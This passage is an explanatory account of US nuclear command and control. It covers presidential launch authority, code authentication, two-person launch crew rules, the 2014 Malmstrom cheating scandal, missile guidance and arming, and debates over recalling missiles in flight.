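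The President has no such deadline when considering whether to use nuclear weapons first. He or she might confer for days or call the Pentagon without consulting anybody.

### Is one person a good safeguard?

Critics of sole authority have two worries. The first is that a President will launch because of a false alarm. The President would probably be hearing the evidence for the first time, perhaps after being woken, from officers whose information might be wrong. General Butler, the former STRATCOM commander who condemned the war plan, told the writer Jonathan Schell that planners had built a system that pushed the President towards launching under attack. If so, requiring a human decision is only a weak check against a mistaken launch.

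The second worry is a President who is drunk, ill, enraged or reckless and orders a strike without any warning of an attack. Officials have sometimes tried to guard against this informally. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense in Nixon's last weeks, reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reminded officers in the Pentagon's command centre that the procedure for a nuclear launch included him. He later told Congress that he was in the chain of communication but not the chain of command. He expected to hear of an order and could advise on it, but had no legal power to stop it.

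Reformers have proposed several changes:

- A bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, first introduced in 2016, would bar the President from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike.
- Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, in *The President and the Bomb* (2018), would require the Secretary of Defense to certify that an order for first use was authentic, and the Attorney General to certify that it was legal.
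- William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, and Tom Collina, in *The Button* (2020), would end sole authority over first use and also rule out launching on warning of an attack.

The main argument against requiring a second approval is that it makes the weapons harder to use when they are needed, and so weakens deterrence. A hypothetical example shows both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose a President would wrongly order a launch in 10% of convincing false alarms, and a second official would also be wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in only 1% of the alarms. But they would hear the same briefing, and the official might defer to the President. If the official went along with half of the President's mistakes, the risk would fall only to 5%. Suppose also that each has a 5% chance of being dead or out of reach in a real attack. Requiring both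 would raise the chance that no order could be given from 5% to almost 10%, unless successors could step in.

Defenders of the present system also say it involves more people than its critics suggest. Peter Feaver, a political scientist who testified to the Senate in 2017, distinguished between the military waking the President and the President waking the military. He argued that in the second case many officials would have to cooperate and would have time to ask why. At the same hearing, Kehler, the former head of STRATCOM, said officers must refuse an illegal order. When senators asked what would happen if he told a President he was not ready to proceed, Kehler said he did not know.

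Kehler's answer shows a weakness in relying on officers to refuse unlawful orders. Military lawyers review the prepared options in advance, so an officer who receives an order for one of them has reason to think it is lawful. But whether a strike is legal also depends on the circumstances in which a President orders it, and officers further down the chain may know little about them.

The case for requiring a second approval is strongest for first use, because the delay would do little harm and the official would have time to form an independent view. It is much weaker during an apparent attack, when the second person would have the same few minutes and the same evidence as the President. Dropping the plan to launch before the warheads land would do more to prevent a launch on a false alarm, but it would risk losing the land-based missiles.

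### When commanders could decide

In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorized certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if the United States or its forces were under attack and there was no time, or no way, to reach him. Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of this arrangement. The National Security Archive has published many of the documents. Ellsberg, who studied command arrangements in the Pacific, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that the commander there had given similar authority to his own subordinates.

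Eisenhower delegated authority to use nuclear weapons so that the United States could still retaliate if an attack killed the President or cut the telephone lines. This meant that an unelected commander might make the decision. A fleet commander knew more than the President about the battle in front of him, but less about diplomacy and events elsewhere.

Some of these instructions left the commander little to judge. Until October 1968, if the United States was attacked and the President was dead or missing, the plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked, the attack was an accident, or the attacker had used only conventional weapons. Johnson's advisers persuaded him to allow smaller responses and to rule out a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Under the old instruction, a commander still had to decide whether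 its conditions had been met and then act, but Washington had already chosen the response, so the role was closer to applying a fixed rule.

Delegation also affects what it means for the President to be in the loop. Under strict sole authority, there is no launch unless the President orders one, but if the President has delegated authority in advance, the President's silence could be one of the conditions that allow someone else to launch.

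The current arrangements are secret. Hays writes that if command centres on the ground are destroyed, the senior officer aboard an airborne command post, with a staff of about 20, can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures for passing on authority. His description doesn't make clear whether the officer could decide to launch or only carry out the decision of a President's lawful successor. If the President dies or cannot serve, authority passes first to the Vice President. This succession is separate from delegation to the military. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything like Britain's "letters of last resort", the Prime Minister's instructions to submarine captains in case their government is destroyed.

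### Checking that it is the President

A President who has decided to strike must prove their identity to an officer on the line, using a card of codes called the "biscuit" that the President is supposed to carry at all times. According to Blair, the officer reads out a short challenge and the President answers with the matching code from the card.

The "nuclear codes", as people often call them, identify the President, much as a bank's security questions identify a customer. Despite the name, they do not launch or unlock weapons. The military holds separate codes that go into the order itself.

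The check depends on the President having the card. After a gunman shot Reagan in March 1981, hospital staff cut off his clothes, and the FBI took his belongings, including the card, as evidence. General Hugh Shelton, a former Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his memoir *Without Hesitation* (2010) that a President's codes went missing for months around 2000, while an aide kept telling the officials who came to inspect them that the President had the card and was busy. A real President might have been unable to prove who he was, which is a failure on the "always" side of the system, but the missing card was not a way to start a war by accident.

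The card also cannot show whether the President is sober, well informed or acting freely. An officer who knows the President's voice might notice that something was wrong, and others on the line might object, but the code would still be correct.

### From a spoken order to a message

The President speaks to a command centre, but missile crews and submarines need a short message in a fixed format. Hays writes that the Pentagon's command centre, working with STRATCOM, formats, authenticates and generates this emergency action message. Cortino and Murphy write that STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska provides these messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines. The two accounts are consistent if several centres can issue the messages, which would also protect against the loss of any one of them.

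Blair put the length of a launch order at about 150 characters. The order identifies the prepared plan, gives the time to carry it out, and includes the codes that crews need. A short message gets through a weak or damaged radio link more easily than a long one. The order can be this short only because planners have already loaded the plan's targets and timing into the crews' equipment.

The public record supports some parts of this process much better than others:

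| Step | Who or what does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to strike and choosing an option | The President | Official statements |
| Checking the President's identity | An officer, using the code card | Former insiders and analysts |
| Composing the message | Command-centre staff, probably completing a standard format on a computer | Partly inference |
| Encrypting it | Machines | Inference from descriptions of the equipment |
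| Addressing and sending it | Machines, probably after staff release the message | Budget documents, with the release step inferred |
| Relaying it | Satellites, radio stations and aircraft, some with crews | Official and press accounts |

American military operators read some emergency action messages aloud over shortwave radio, as strings of letters and digits, and hobbyists regularly hear them. Most are presumably tests or routine instructions, since this kind of message has many uses. Voice is slow, but it works with simple equipment and gives the forces another way to receive an order if a data network fails.

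### Old computers and many routes

Automatic relay matters most when the command centre has to reach hundreds of crews within a few minutes. One network that does this is the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS). HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a summary of an Air Force budget document, describes it as a high-speed, secure network that distributes emergency action messages and other instructions. It also carries reports on the state of the forces back to their commanders. SACCS is the main "non-survivable" network of its type, meaning it was not designed to keep working through a nuclear attack.

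SACCS became famous in 2014, when the television programme *60 Minutes* showed missile crews using its eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage in June 2019, according to a C4ISRNET article reprinted in USAF CSDS's *CSDS News and Analysis Issue 1389* (2019). The change affected only storage, though popular accounts sometimes treat it as the modernization of the whole system. Federal auditors had found SACCS running on a 1970s IBM computer in 2016, and in 2019 it was unclear whether planned upgrades to other parts had happened. Civilian technicians were still repairing circuit boards under microscopes, and young Air Force programmers were rewriting the software.

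Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron maintained SACCS, saw its age as an advantage. "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," he told the reporter, referring to the number that identifies a device on an internet-style network. His claim is too strong. Isolation removes many routes that an outside attacker could use, but it does not protect a computer from a dishonest insider or a faulty part.

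The Air Force's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, part of its 2016 budget request, listed the replacement of SACCS as a new project because the system was old and spare parts were running out. Two years later, the corresponding document warned that the shortage endangered Global Strike Command's ability to meet the Joint Chiefs' standards for nuclear communications.

Progress has been slow. According to the 2026 budget documents, the replacement was still in "technology maturation and risk reduction", which precedes full development. The Air Force planned to deliver it in stages through 2030. From 2016 to 2026, the budget line that contains the project received about $176 million, some of which may have paid for other work. HigherGov records a request of $24.1 million for 2026, but Congress provided $13.4 million. The Department of the Air Force asked for $44.4 million for 2027.

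The new design will use Internet Protocol, which gives devices the network addresses that Rossi was glad the old system lacked. A closed military network can use this standard, so launch orders need not travel over the public internet. The change should make the system easier to repair and to connect with other networks, including those of the new Sentinel missile. However, the system's security will depend more on constant monitoring and less on having unusual equipment, and the plans include a new centre to monitor the network.

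Command centres send a launch order by several routes at the same time, so losing SACCS alone would not stop them from sending it. Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites carry protected messages worldwide. The first was launched in 2010, and the head of STRATCOM testified in February 2024 that all of them were in orbit and that the command-post terminals that use them were "nearing fully-fielded status", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). General Davis told the Senate that the Air Force is also developing a digital network that does not rely on space.

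Aircraft provide another route. The Navy's E-6B trails a very long wire antenna that transmits at very low frequency, because such signals penetrate seawater far enough to reach a submerged submarine. Hays says the E-6B also transmits at extremely low frequency, but this is almost certainly a mistake, because those signals needed enormous antennas on the ground, and the Navy closed its two stations for them in 2004.

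Other crews fly aircraft that serve as a backup command post, equipped to receive and relay the President's orders and to launch land-based missiles from the air. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Starting to Ramp Up Development of New NC3 Aircraft* reports that the Air Force recently took this mission back from the Navy, which had performed it for more than 25 years. The Air Force may buy new aircraft for the mission or assign it to the planned successor of the E-4B.

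### What a valid code proves

Sending the same order by many routes creates more places where it could be corrupted, so the receiver needs to know that the message is intact and came from a proper source. A machine checks this by calculation. Identifying the President is a separate problem and relies on something that only the President should have.

The check number that NORAD added after the false alarms of 1980 is the simplest kind. Suppose the sender adds up the digits in a message and attaches the total. If a faulty chip changes 000 to 002, the receiver calculates a total of 2, which doesn't match the attached 0, and rejects the message. This catches many accidental errors but doesn't prevent forgery, because anyone who knows the formula can attach the right total to a false message.

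To guard against forgery, the sender can calculate a tag from both the message and a secret key that the receiver shares. Changing the message changes the tag, and someone without the key can't work out the new one. Suppose a tag has six characters, each drawn from the 26 letters and 10 digits. There are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible tags. A random guess would almost never pass, and even a million different guesses would have only about one chance in 2,200 of including the right tag. A seventh character would raise the number of possible tags to 78 billion. (This is a toy example, and the real formats are secret.)

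American crews also compare the order with sealed authenticators, which are codes distributed in advance. Hays notes that these are time-sensitive, which helps prevent an old order from passing as a new one. None of these checks involves the President's card. The crew confirms that the message came from someone with access to the right codes, and relies on the command centre to have confirmed that the President gave the order.

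The calculation also can't catch mistakes made before it starts. If an officer mishears the President and enters the wrong plan, the computer will produce a valid tag for the wrong order. Only people who heard the original order, or who read it back to the President, can notice the error.

A similar mistake happened in February 1971 with the Emergency Broadcast System, which the government would have used to warn the public of an attack. An operator at NORAD's headquarters meant to send the weekly test to radio and television stations but used the wrong tape. The stations received an emergency alert with the day's correct code word, "hatefulness", which they could check against a sealed envelope. The authentication worked as designed, even though the alert was false. Some stations interrupted their programmes, while others assumed the alert was an error because it had arrived at the normal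 time for a test. It took about 40 minutes to send a cancellation with its own valid code word.

Codes can't establish whether an order is wise, so an order that a President gives because of a false alarm will still pass the card and tag checks and be relayed. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for a missile crew, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane President. The Air Force decided that he didn't need to know, removed him from the course and later discharged him.

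## What do launch crews check, and why are there two of them?

A launch crew can check an order's codes but not the President's reasons for giving it. Requiring two people, and normally two crews, stops any one person from launching a weapon by mistake or on purpose. This works well against a rogue officer but much less well against a false order that would convince anyone.

### From the message to the key turn

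Minuteman III missiles stand in unmanned silos on the northern Great Plains. Crews of two officers monitor them from underground launch control centres miles away. The crew in each centre is responsible for ten missiles day to day, and a squadron has five centres and 50 missiles.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a launch from Delta One, a South Dakota centre that is now a museum. With details of the codes added from other published accounts, the sequence is:

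1. An alarm sounds, and a coded message comes over the loudspeakers.
2. The officers decode the message and compare it with a sealed authenticator.
3. If it matches, they open a small red safe and take out two launch keys.
4. They enter the unlock code that came with the order. This "enables" the missiles, which will then accept a launch command.
5. They strap themselves into their chairs. The commander reads out the letters of the countdown, and the deputy repeats each one.
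6. They turn their keys at the same moment.

The crew's whole job takes less than five minutes. At Delta One the key switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. On newer equipment, Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button*, an official Air Force article, a crew must turn a key and three switches together, which is more than one person can manage.

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires both officers to authenticate an order before they start to enable or launch a missile. The 1996 edition, *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Weapon Systems*, has almost the same wording. Commanders may depart from many of the safety rules in an emergency, but they may never fire a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

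Launch crews work in pairs under the two-person rule, which also covers maintenance and transport. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) gives the rule's purpose as ensuring that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The second person must therefore understand the task well enough to notice a mistake. Under the instruction, leaving someone alone with the opportunity to tamper is a violation even if nothing happens.

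### Why a second crew has to agree

A crew turns its keys to send a "launch vote", and a missile launch requires votes from two separate crews. The second vote can come from another launch centre or from an airborne command post.

Other crews can also block a launch. The 2023 rules normally require at least two centres to monitor each silo and be able to inhibit a launch from it. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch command must start the inhibit procedure immediately. A timer gives the other crews at least 30 minutes to notice and stop a single launch vote. In 1996 the minimum was six hours for one version of the system.

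The timer suggests that a single vote could eventually take effect if nobody cancelled it. This would make sense after an attack that left only one centre working, but it seems to contradict an officer whom Wiese quotes as saying, "One crew can't launch by themselves." He may have been describing normal conditions. If a single vote can take effect, a second crew could cancel the launch but wouldn't have to act for it to proceed. With one vote or two, the crew would still need the unlock code from the order.

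Requiring any two votes out of five also helps ensure that a valid order is carried out. Suppose each officer has a 1% chance of failing to act on a valid order because of illness, error or refusal. Both members of a crew would then act about 98% of the time. If the missiles needed votes from two particular crews, the order would fail about 4% of the time. With any two of the five, it would fail less than once in a million times, provided that all the centres survive and the crews fail independently. According to Wiese, several crews can also override one that tries to block an authorized launch.

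These safeguards depend on communications. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that a launch control centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles for nearly 45 minutes in October 2010, apparently because a centre had transmitted out of turn. Crews isolated the problem and restored the system. When crews cannot monitor a silo, current rules require a security team of at least two people to guard it.

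### Submarines and bombers

A submarine at sea can't wait for a neighbouring centre's vote, so the check has to take place within one crew. In Blair's published accounts, the captain, the executive officer and two others authenticate the order. Wikipedia's article on the two-person rule, which Knowledge (XXG) reproduces, describes a two-lock safe for the sealed authenticators and launch keys divided among crew members who can each reach only their own. None of these details comes from an official document.

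The US Department of Defense confirms that a submarine crew needs an authorization code from outside the vessel to launch. Crews did not need one for most of the Cold War. The Navy had long resisted this requirement because a submarine that lost contact with its commanders might be unable to retaliate.

Sharing the check among several officers makes it harder for one of them to act alone. But the officers are less independent of each other than two missile crews are, because they serve under the same captain, have lived together for weeks, and receive the order through the same radio room.

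A bomber crew also needs an outside code to complete a circuit before the weapons can be used, but the crew of a second aircraft does not have to vote. However, a bomber takes hours to reach its target, and Harvey points out in his Nautilus Institute paper that two-way communications allow commanders to recall it, which they cannot do with a ballistic missile.

### Codes that the crew does not have

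Two people can conspire, so the two-person rule also needs locks that the pair cannot open on their own. A permissive action link is a device in or on a weapon that prevents anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. President Kennedy ordered the first ones in 1962, for American weapons stationed in Europe. Missile, submarine and bomber crews also need codes from outside, which serve the same purpose, but the US Department of Defense classes these separately because they control the launch system as a whole.

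Split knowledge applies the same principle to the people who prepare and deliver the codes. The 2023 rules forbid any person or courier team from having a combination of codes and equipment that would reveal what is needed to enable or launch a weapon.

Until 1977, Minuteman crews did not need an outside code because their launch centres held the unlock code. Blair (2015) quotes a declassified history of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. The remaining crews would have to go on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one officer sleep during a shift, which weakened the two-person rule. To compensate, SAC removed the code from the launch centres and arranged to send it with the launch order. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* reports that the programme cut the number of crew members by a third.

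Blair also claims that before 1977 the code was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair replies by citing an instruction in a 1973 technical manual to keep the switches at eight zeros "under normal conditions". The instruction doesn't prove that crews would have left them there for a launch, though Blair, a former launch officer, says they would have. SAC's own history supports his broader point that the crew already had everything it needed inside the centre.

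The 1977 change is a rare documented case of the military relaxing a human check and installing a technical one in its place. One officer may still sleep today, but both must be awake at certain times, such as when the authenticator container is unlocked or, with some exceptions, when a visitor is present.

Some code handling has since been automated. MilitarySpot's *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely* (2024) reports that crews changed codes across the whole missile force from their launch centres, a job that had required maintenance teams to visit each silo. Fewer people now have to travel with secret material, but the process relies more on the network that carries it.

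### Why the second person may add nothing

Suppose an officer accepts one bad order in 10,000. If a second officer errs equally often and independently, both will accept the same bad order once in 100 million times (10,000 × 10,000). On the same assumptions, all four officers in two crews would accept it once in 10 quadrillion times.

These figures apply to mistakes people make independently, such as misreading a character. But both officers receive the same message and check it against matching codes, so if a false order contained everything a real one should, a careful second officer would accept it for the same reasons as the first.

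If only one error in a hundred is of this shared kind, the two officers will be wrong together about once in a million times, a hundred times as often as the simple calculation predicts. A second crew would barely reduce this rate, because it would receive the same false message. If all errors were shared, four people would be wrong together as often as one person is wrong alone.

Adding a different kind of check would help more than adding people to do the same one. In June 1980, for example, officers dismissed a false alarm after checking separate sensor data. Published accounts of a Minuteman launch include no equivalent step, such as calling a second command centre to ask whether the President gave the order. Such a call would take time, and in a real attack the communication lines might be down.

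### How well do the crews perform?

The military screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons. The screening includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel files and an interview. Supervisors keep watching for problems afterwards. New launch officers train for two to three months in California and another month or two at their base, according to University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016). They then practise regularly in simulators.

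Hayes cites regular tests of the nuclear command system, including simulated launches twice a year. The published evidence doesn't include the results, and no exercise can show how people would behave if they believed the order was real.

A scandal at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana provides better evidence about the crews' habits. Launch officers there took monthly tests with a pass mark of 90% (Raatz, 2014, *Air Force Global Strike Command taking aggressive action to address crew force*). Investigators looking into drug use found test material on officers' phones (Harper, 2014, *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns*).

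*Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) gives the fullest account of the cheating, which lasted from November 2011 to November 2013 and involved exams on emergency war orders, the messages about targeting and launching missiles. Four junior officers, whom investigators nicknamed "the librarians", were at the centre of it. One text message included a photograph of a classified answer. Investigators found no sign of cheating at the other two missile bases.

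The investigation implicated 100 officers, about half of the launch officers at the base, and cleared nine of them. *Air Force Relieves, Disciplines Officers in Cheating Scandal* (Garamone, 2014) reports that the other 91 were facing discipline. Burns counts 82 because another office was handling nine of the cases separately. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Malmstrom Cheating Investigation Wraps Up* adds that all 91 were lieutenants or captains, and that the punishments ranged from letters of counselling to courts-martial. The Air Force also removed nine of their superiors, none of whom had taken part in the cheating, and the wing commander resigned.

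Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James blamed an "unhealthy emphasis on perfection" and promised major changes to training and testing. The Air Force later graded the monthly tests only as pass or fail, which reduced the incentive to chase perfect scores. It had $19 million that year for improvements such as refurbishing the launch centres, and it asked Congress for $455 million the next year to sustain the missile squadrons and their helicopter and communications support.

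The scandal undermines two assumptions behind the two-person rule. The rule assumes that the two officers' errors are independent, but officers who copy the same wrong answer may later make the same mistake. It also assumes that officers will report each other, but some of those implicated had known about the cheating and said nothing. The scandal doesn't show that crews would have mishandled a real order, since they also trained in simulators and had checklists.

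Crews have broken simpler rules too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* describes two incidents in 2013 when crews deliberately left the blast door of their launch centre open while one officer slept. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013. These range from mechanical failures to intentional violations of safety rules, so the total is a poor measure of how launch crews behave.

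### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering, the officer who lost his place on the missile course in 1973, had served in Vietnam as a rescue pilot and was expecting a promotion. Accounts of what he asked differ. In Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he approached his teacher after class and asked how he could know that an order came from a sane President. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How One Decision Maker Triggered the End of the World* (1975), published while his case was still news, he asked how crews could be sure that an order was "a properly authorized one". Authentication gives crews fairly good assurance that an order was properly authorized, but it can't show whether the President who gave it was sane.

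According to Ron Rosenbaum's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (Slate, 2011), Hering told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, so he had to know whether a launch order was lawful. The Air Force answered that this was beyond his "need to know", but Hering told an interviewer that he did have a need to know, "because I am a human being".

After two years of appeals he had to leave the Air Force, but he kept a retiree's benefits. He became a long-haul truck driver, then a counsellor for the Salvation Army, and volunteered on a suicide hotline. He told Rosenbaum that he had felt ashamed, though he thought he had acted properly, and that he would ask the question again. He also wondered whether he had been "a good match" for the job.

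The Federation of American Scientists disagreed with the Air Force. It argued that anyone who trained to fire missiles without thinking to ask such a question was unfit to be an officer, and it asked the Secretary of Defense to reinstate him.

### Conscience or drill?

People who see the crews as a moral safeguard point out that officers must refuse unlawful orders, and that a human can hesitate where a machine would not. Their best-known example comes from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. American ships were dropping small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and according to a crew member's later account, its exhausted captain wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, helped talk him out of it. But Moscow had not ordered the captain to fire, so the case shows that a second officer can prevent an unauthorized launch, not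 that he would refuse an authentic order.

The Air Force selects and trains its crews to obey such an order. Wiese writes that its screening programme removes both people who might launch without the President's order and those "less likely to turn keys when ordered". In *They did what* (2011), an article in the school newspaper The Kirkwood Call, a former trainee recalls watching classified films of weapons effects and then being given a form on which to promise to launch if the President gave a valid order. He did not finish the course. This is one man's memory, but it fits the official description of the screening.

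Defenders of this training argue that deterrence depends on it. If an adversary thought that crews would debate each order, an attack might seem less risky. Defenders could add that an underground crew has little basis for debating an order, and might be no wiser to refuse it than to obey, because the crew doesn't see the warning data or hear the President's conference.

The voting system also means that one officer's refusal to launch would probably not save anyone, though it would matter morally to that officer. Suppose one officer in five would refuse to act but would not try to block the launch. Both members of a crew would then act 64% of the time, but at least two of the five crews would still vote to launch about 94% of the time. Even if half the officers refused, the launch would go ahead in more than a third of cases.

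The crews are therefore a much better safeguard against an unauthorized launch than against a bad decision by the President. They are supposed to act mechanically, and a computer could compare two codes faster and more accurately. One reason to keep people in the job, as in warning assessment, is that identical programs would all make the same mistake. People might notice something odd, such as an order arriving on a quiet day with no previous alert. It is unknown whether they would act on that doubt, and their training discourages it.

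## What do machines do by themselves after the crew acts?

Once two crews have voted to launch a land-based missile, machines run the countdown, steer the missile and arm the warhead, and nobody on the ground can call the missile back.

*A Simulation of Minuteman Trajectories* (Baylor, 2016) gives the most detailed public timeline. Baylor, a trajectory engineer at Strategic Air Command in the 1980s, used published data to simulate an early model, the Minuteman IB. He describes the simulation as useless for actual targeting, but it gives the order of events and realistic times for a flight of about 10,000 kilometres.

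| Time from lift-off | What happens |
|---|---|
| −20 seconds | A safety switch closes |
| −14 seconds | The missile's own batteries start |
| −10 seconds | The computer moves the first-stage nozzles and checks that they respond |
| −6 seconds | The computer orders the silo door blown open |
| 0 | The first stage lifts the missile, which pulls out a cable and so signals "missile away" to the launch centre |
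| 3 seconds | The missile tips over towards its target |
| 1 minute | The first stage burns out and the second takes over |
| 3 minutes | The computer shuts down the third stage and releases the warhead |
| Just over 35 minutes | The warhead starts to re-enter the atmosphere |

If planners have set a delay so that the warhead arrives at a particular time, the equipment waits until the delay runs out before starting the countdown. Baylor does not mention whether a crew could still cancel the launch during that wait.

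Today's Minuteman III follows much the same order. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's fact sheet *Boeing LGM-30G Minuteman III* says a launch takes about 60 seconds, including a final readiness check. Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* gives two minutes for the launch process, probably because the two sources measure from different starting points. Baylor calculates that the Minuteman II could reach a target 8,500 kilometres away in 24 minutes on a low path or almost 45 minutes on a high one.

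### Steering without outside help

The missile navigates by inertial guidance. Instruments on a stable platform measure its acceleration, and the computer adds up these measurements to work out its speed and position. The guidance system needs no radio signal, so an enemy can't jam it.

During the first minute of flight, the computer only keeps the missile's nose pointing along its direction of travel, because flying even slightly sideways through dense air could break the missile apart. If wind pushes the missile off course, the computer corrects for this later, in thinner air. Early guidance programs steered the missile back to its original path, while later ones calculated a new path from its current position, which took far more computing.

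The computer then has to stop the engine at the right moment. It keeps calculating one quantity:

*velocity to be gained = velocity needed to reach the target − present velocity*

When this reaches zero, the Minuteman IB's computer opens vents in the third stage. The pressure inside collapses and the fuel stops burning. No human could time this by hand. If the missile is gaining 50 metres per second every second, stopping a tenth of a second late would add 5 metres per second, which would move the impact point by about 30 kilometres on a 10,000-kilometre flight.

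After the Minuteman III's main engines stop, an extra stage called the "bus" manoeuvres and can release up to three warheads. A treaty long limited each missile to one warhead, but the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center reports a test in March 2026 with two unarmed re-entry vehicles.

### Arming the warhead

In Baylor's timeline, the flight computer runs a series of safety checks and sends the first arming signals within a quarter of a second of engine shutdown. Springs push the warhead away, and small motors turn it to the right angle and spin it to keep it stable. The final arming steps come at re-entry, and their details are classified.

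Modern American warheads need both a signal of human intent and evidence of a real flight. A second electrical gate opens only when sensors detect flight conditions, such as the acceleration of a launch. Designers also include parts that are essential for detonation but fail early in a fire, before the heat can damage the gates. A warhead that burns in its silo or falls off a truck should therefore stay unarmed.

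These sensors can't tell a justified launch from a mistaken one, because the missile accelerates in the same way in both.

### Why nobody can call a missile back

*Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) says that no American land-based, submarine-launched or cruise missile can be recalled or deactivated after launch, and that this was a deliberate choice. Allen is a retired Marine general and Levin runs a technology company.

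The technology for destroying a missile in flight is old. For test launches, the Air Force picks a missile at random from the force and removes the nuclear material. Technicians then spend months adding measuring equipment, backup navigation and explosives that can destroy the missile if the test goes wrong (Stars and Stripes, 2025). *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) reports that a safety officer once came within seconds of blowing up a Trident II submarine missile during a test.

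Strategic Air Command refused to put such explosives on operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to set them off. General Power, its commander during the 1961 alarm, warned that a destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon. Allen and Levin quote him from Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, so the evidence for the official reason is second-hand.

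The worry is that one cause could disable many missiles at once. If faulty receivers wrongly destroyed one missile in a hundred, a force of 400 would lose about four, which planners could allow for. A stolen code that worked on every missile could destroy all 400.

In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless each promised to make every effort to "render harmless or destroy" a weapon launched by accident or without authorization. Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that the United States had never built the means to do this to a missile in flight. He proposed a system that would detect a launch, let national leaders decide whether to abort it, and relay a coded destruct signal by satellite.

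An enemy would have about a one in 43 million chance of guessing the code if it were a string of 32 ones and zeros, as Frankel suggested, and attempts were limited to 100. He also proposed a second code to protect against theft, which would permanently switch off the destruct circuit once leaders had made an irrevocable decision to attack.

That second code doesn't solve the problem for a launch on warning, the case where recall is most valuable. A President who launches on a warning that might be false would want to keep the option of destroying the missiles, so the circuit would have to stay on and a stolen code would still work.

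The target country must also believe that the missile is gone. Switching off the warhead would be the cheapest method, but Russian radars would still detect it approaching. Frankel therefore preferred an explosion the other side could see. He suggested that even a very small nuclear explosion in space might work, because satellites could detect its X-rays, whereas a country could fake a conventional explosion.

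A recall system might also make leaders more willing to launch. Frankel estimated that it would give them about 20 more minutes to find out whether an attack was real, and he thought this could make the threat to launch on warning more believable. He acknowledged that a President might use it to "play chicken", though he found this unrealistic. If recall worked nine times in ten but made a President ten times as likely to launch on a false alarm, it would prevent no disasters overall, even if the other side always waited to see the missiles destroyed.

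Frankel could find no official study of the idea, but the Pentagon soon produced one. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes a review, led by the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, that considered destruct devices for all American nuclear missiles and bombs. Its study group identified five options, labelled "passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source". The government has released only a redacted version, and the recommendations on destruct devices are still secret. By about 1997, the Navy had adopted the other measure the review considered, coded locks on submarine weapons.

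Allen and Levin want the Air Force to include an abort command in the Sentinel, the planned successor to the Minuteman III. They argue that engineers can now protect a one-way radio link well enough. Depending on the stage of flight, the command could destroy the rocket, send it into outer space or disarm the warhead. They assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics, so their case is stronger against the old fear of hostile radio signals than against Power's fear of insiders.

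The case for recall is much stronger for one stray missile than for hundreds fired on a false warning. With only one missile in flight, the President could probably still communicate, and the other side would have less reason to retaliate before the missile blew up.

### Submarines and bombers

Unlike a silo, a submarine moves, and its missile starts with the submarine's speed. Fire-control computers on board take the submarine's position and motion from its navigation system, calculate the data for each missile and load the data into it just before launch. Gas pressure then pushes the missile out of its tube, and the first stage ignites after the missile leaves the water. In flight, the Trident II's guidance system sights on stars to correct remaining errors in the missile's starting position.

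Launching from a submarine takes longer than launching from a silo. Brown and Lewis give 12 minutes for the submarine process. The crew can stop at any point before firing, but Frankel notes that the commander has no further responsibility once the weapon has been launched.

A bomber's computers can navigate and fly much of the route, but the crew can turn back at any time before releasing a weapon. Bomber crews in the early 1960s needed a further order to continue, so they would have abandoned the attack if none arrived. A missile in flight continues whether or not anyone sends it a message.

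| Weapon | Last chance for a person to stop it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile | Before the launch votes take effect | A flight of about 30 minutes |
| Submarine missile | Before the crew fires | A flight of about 15 minutes, or longer from farther away |
| Bomb from an aircraft | Release near the target, often hours after take-off | The bomb's fall |
| Cruise missile from an aircraft | Release far from the target | A flight that can last hours |

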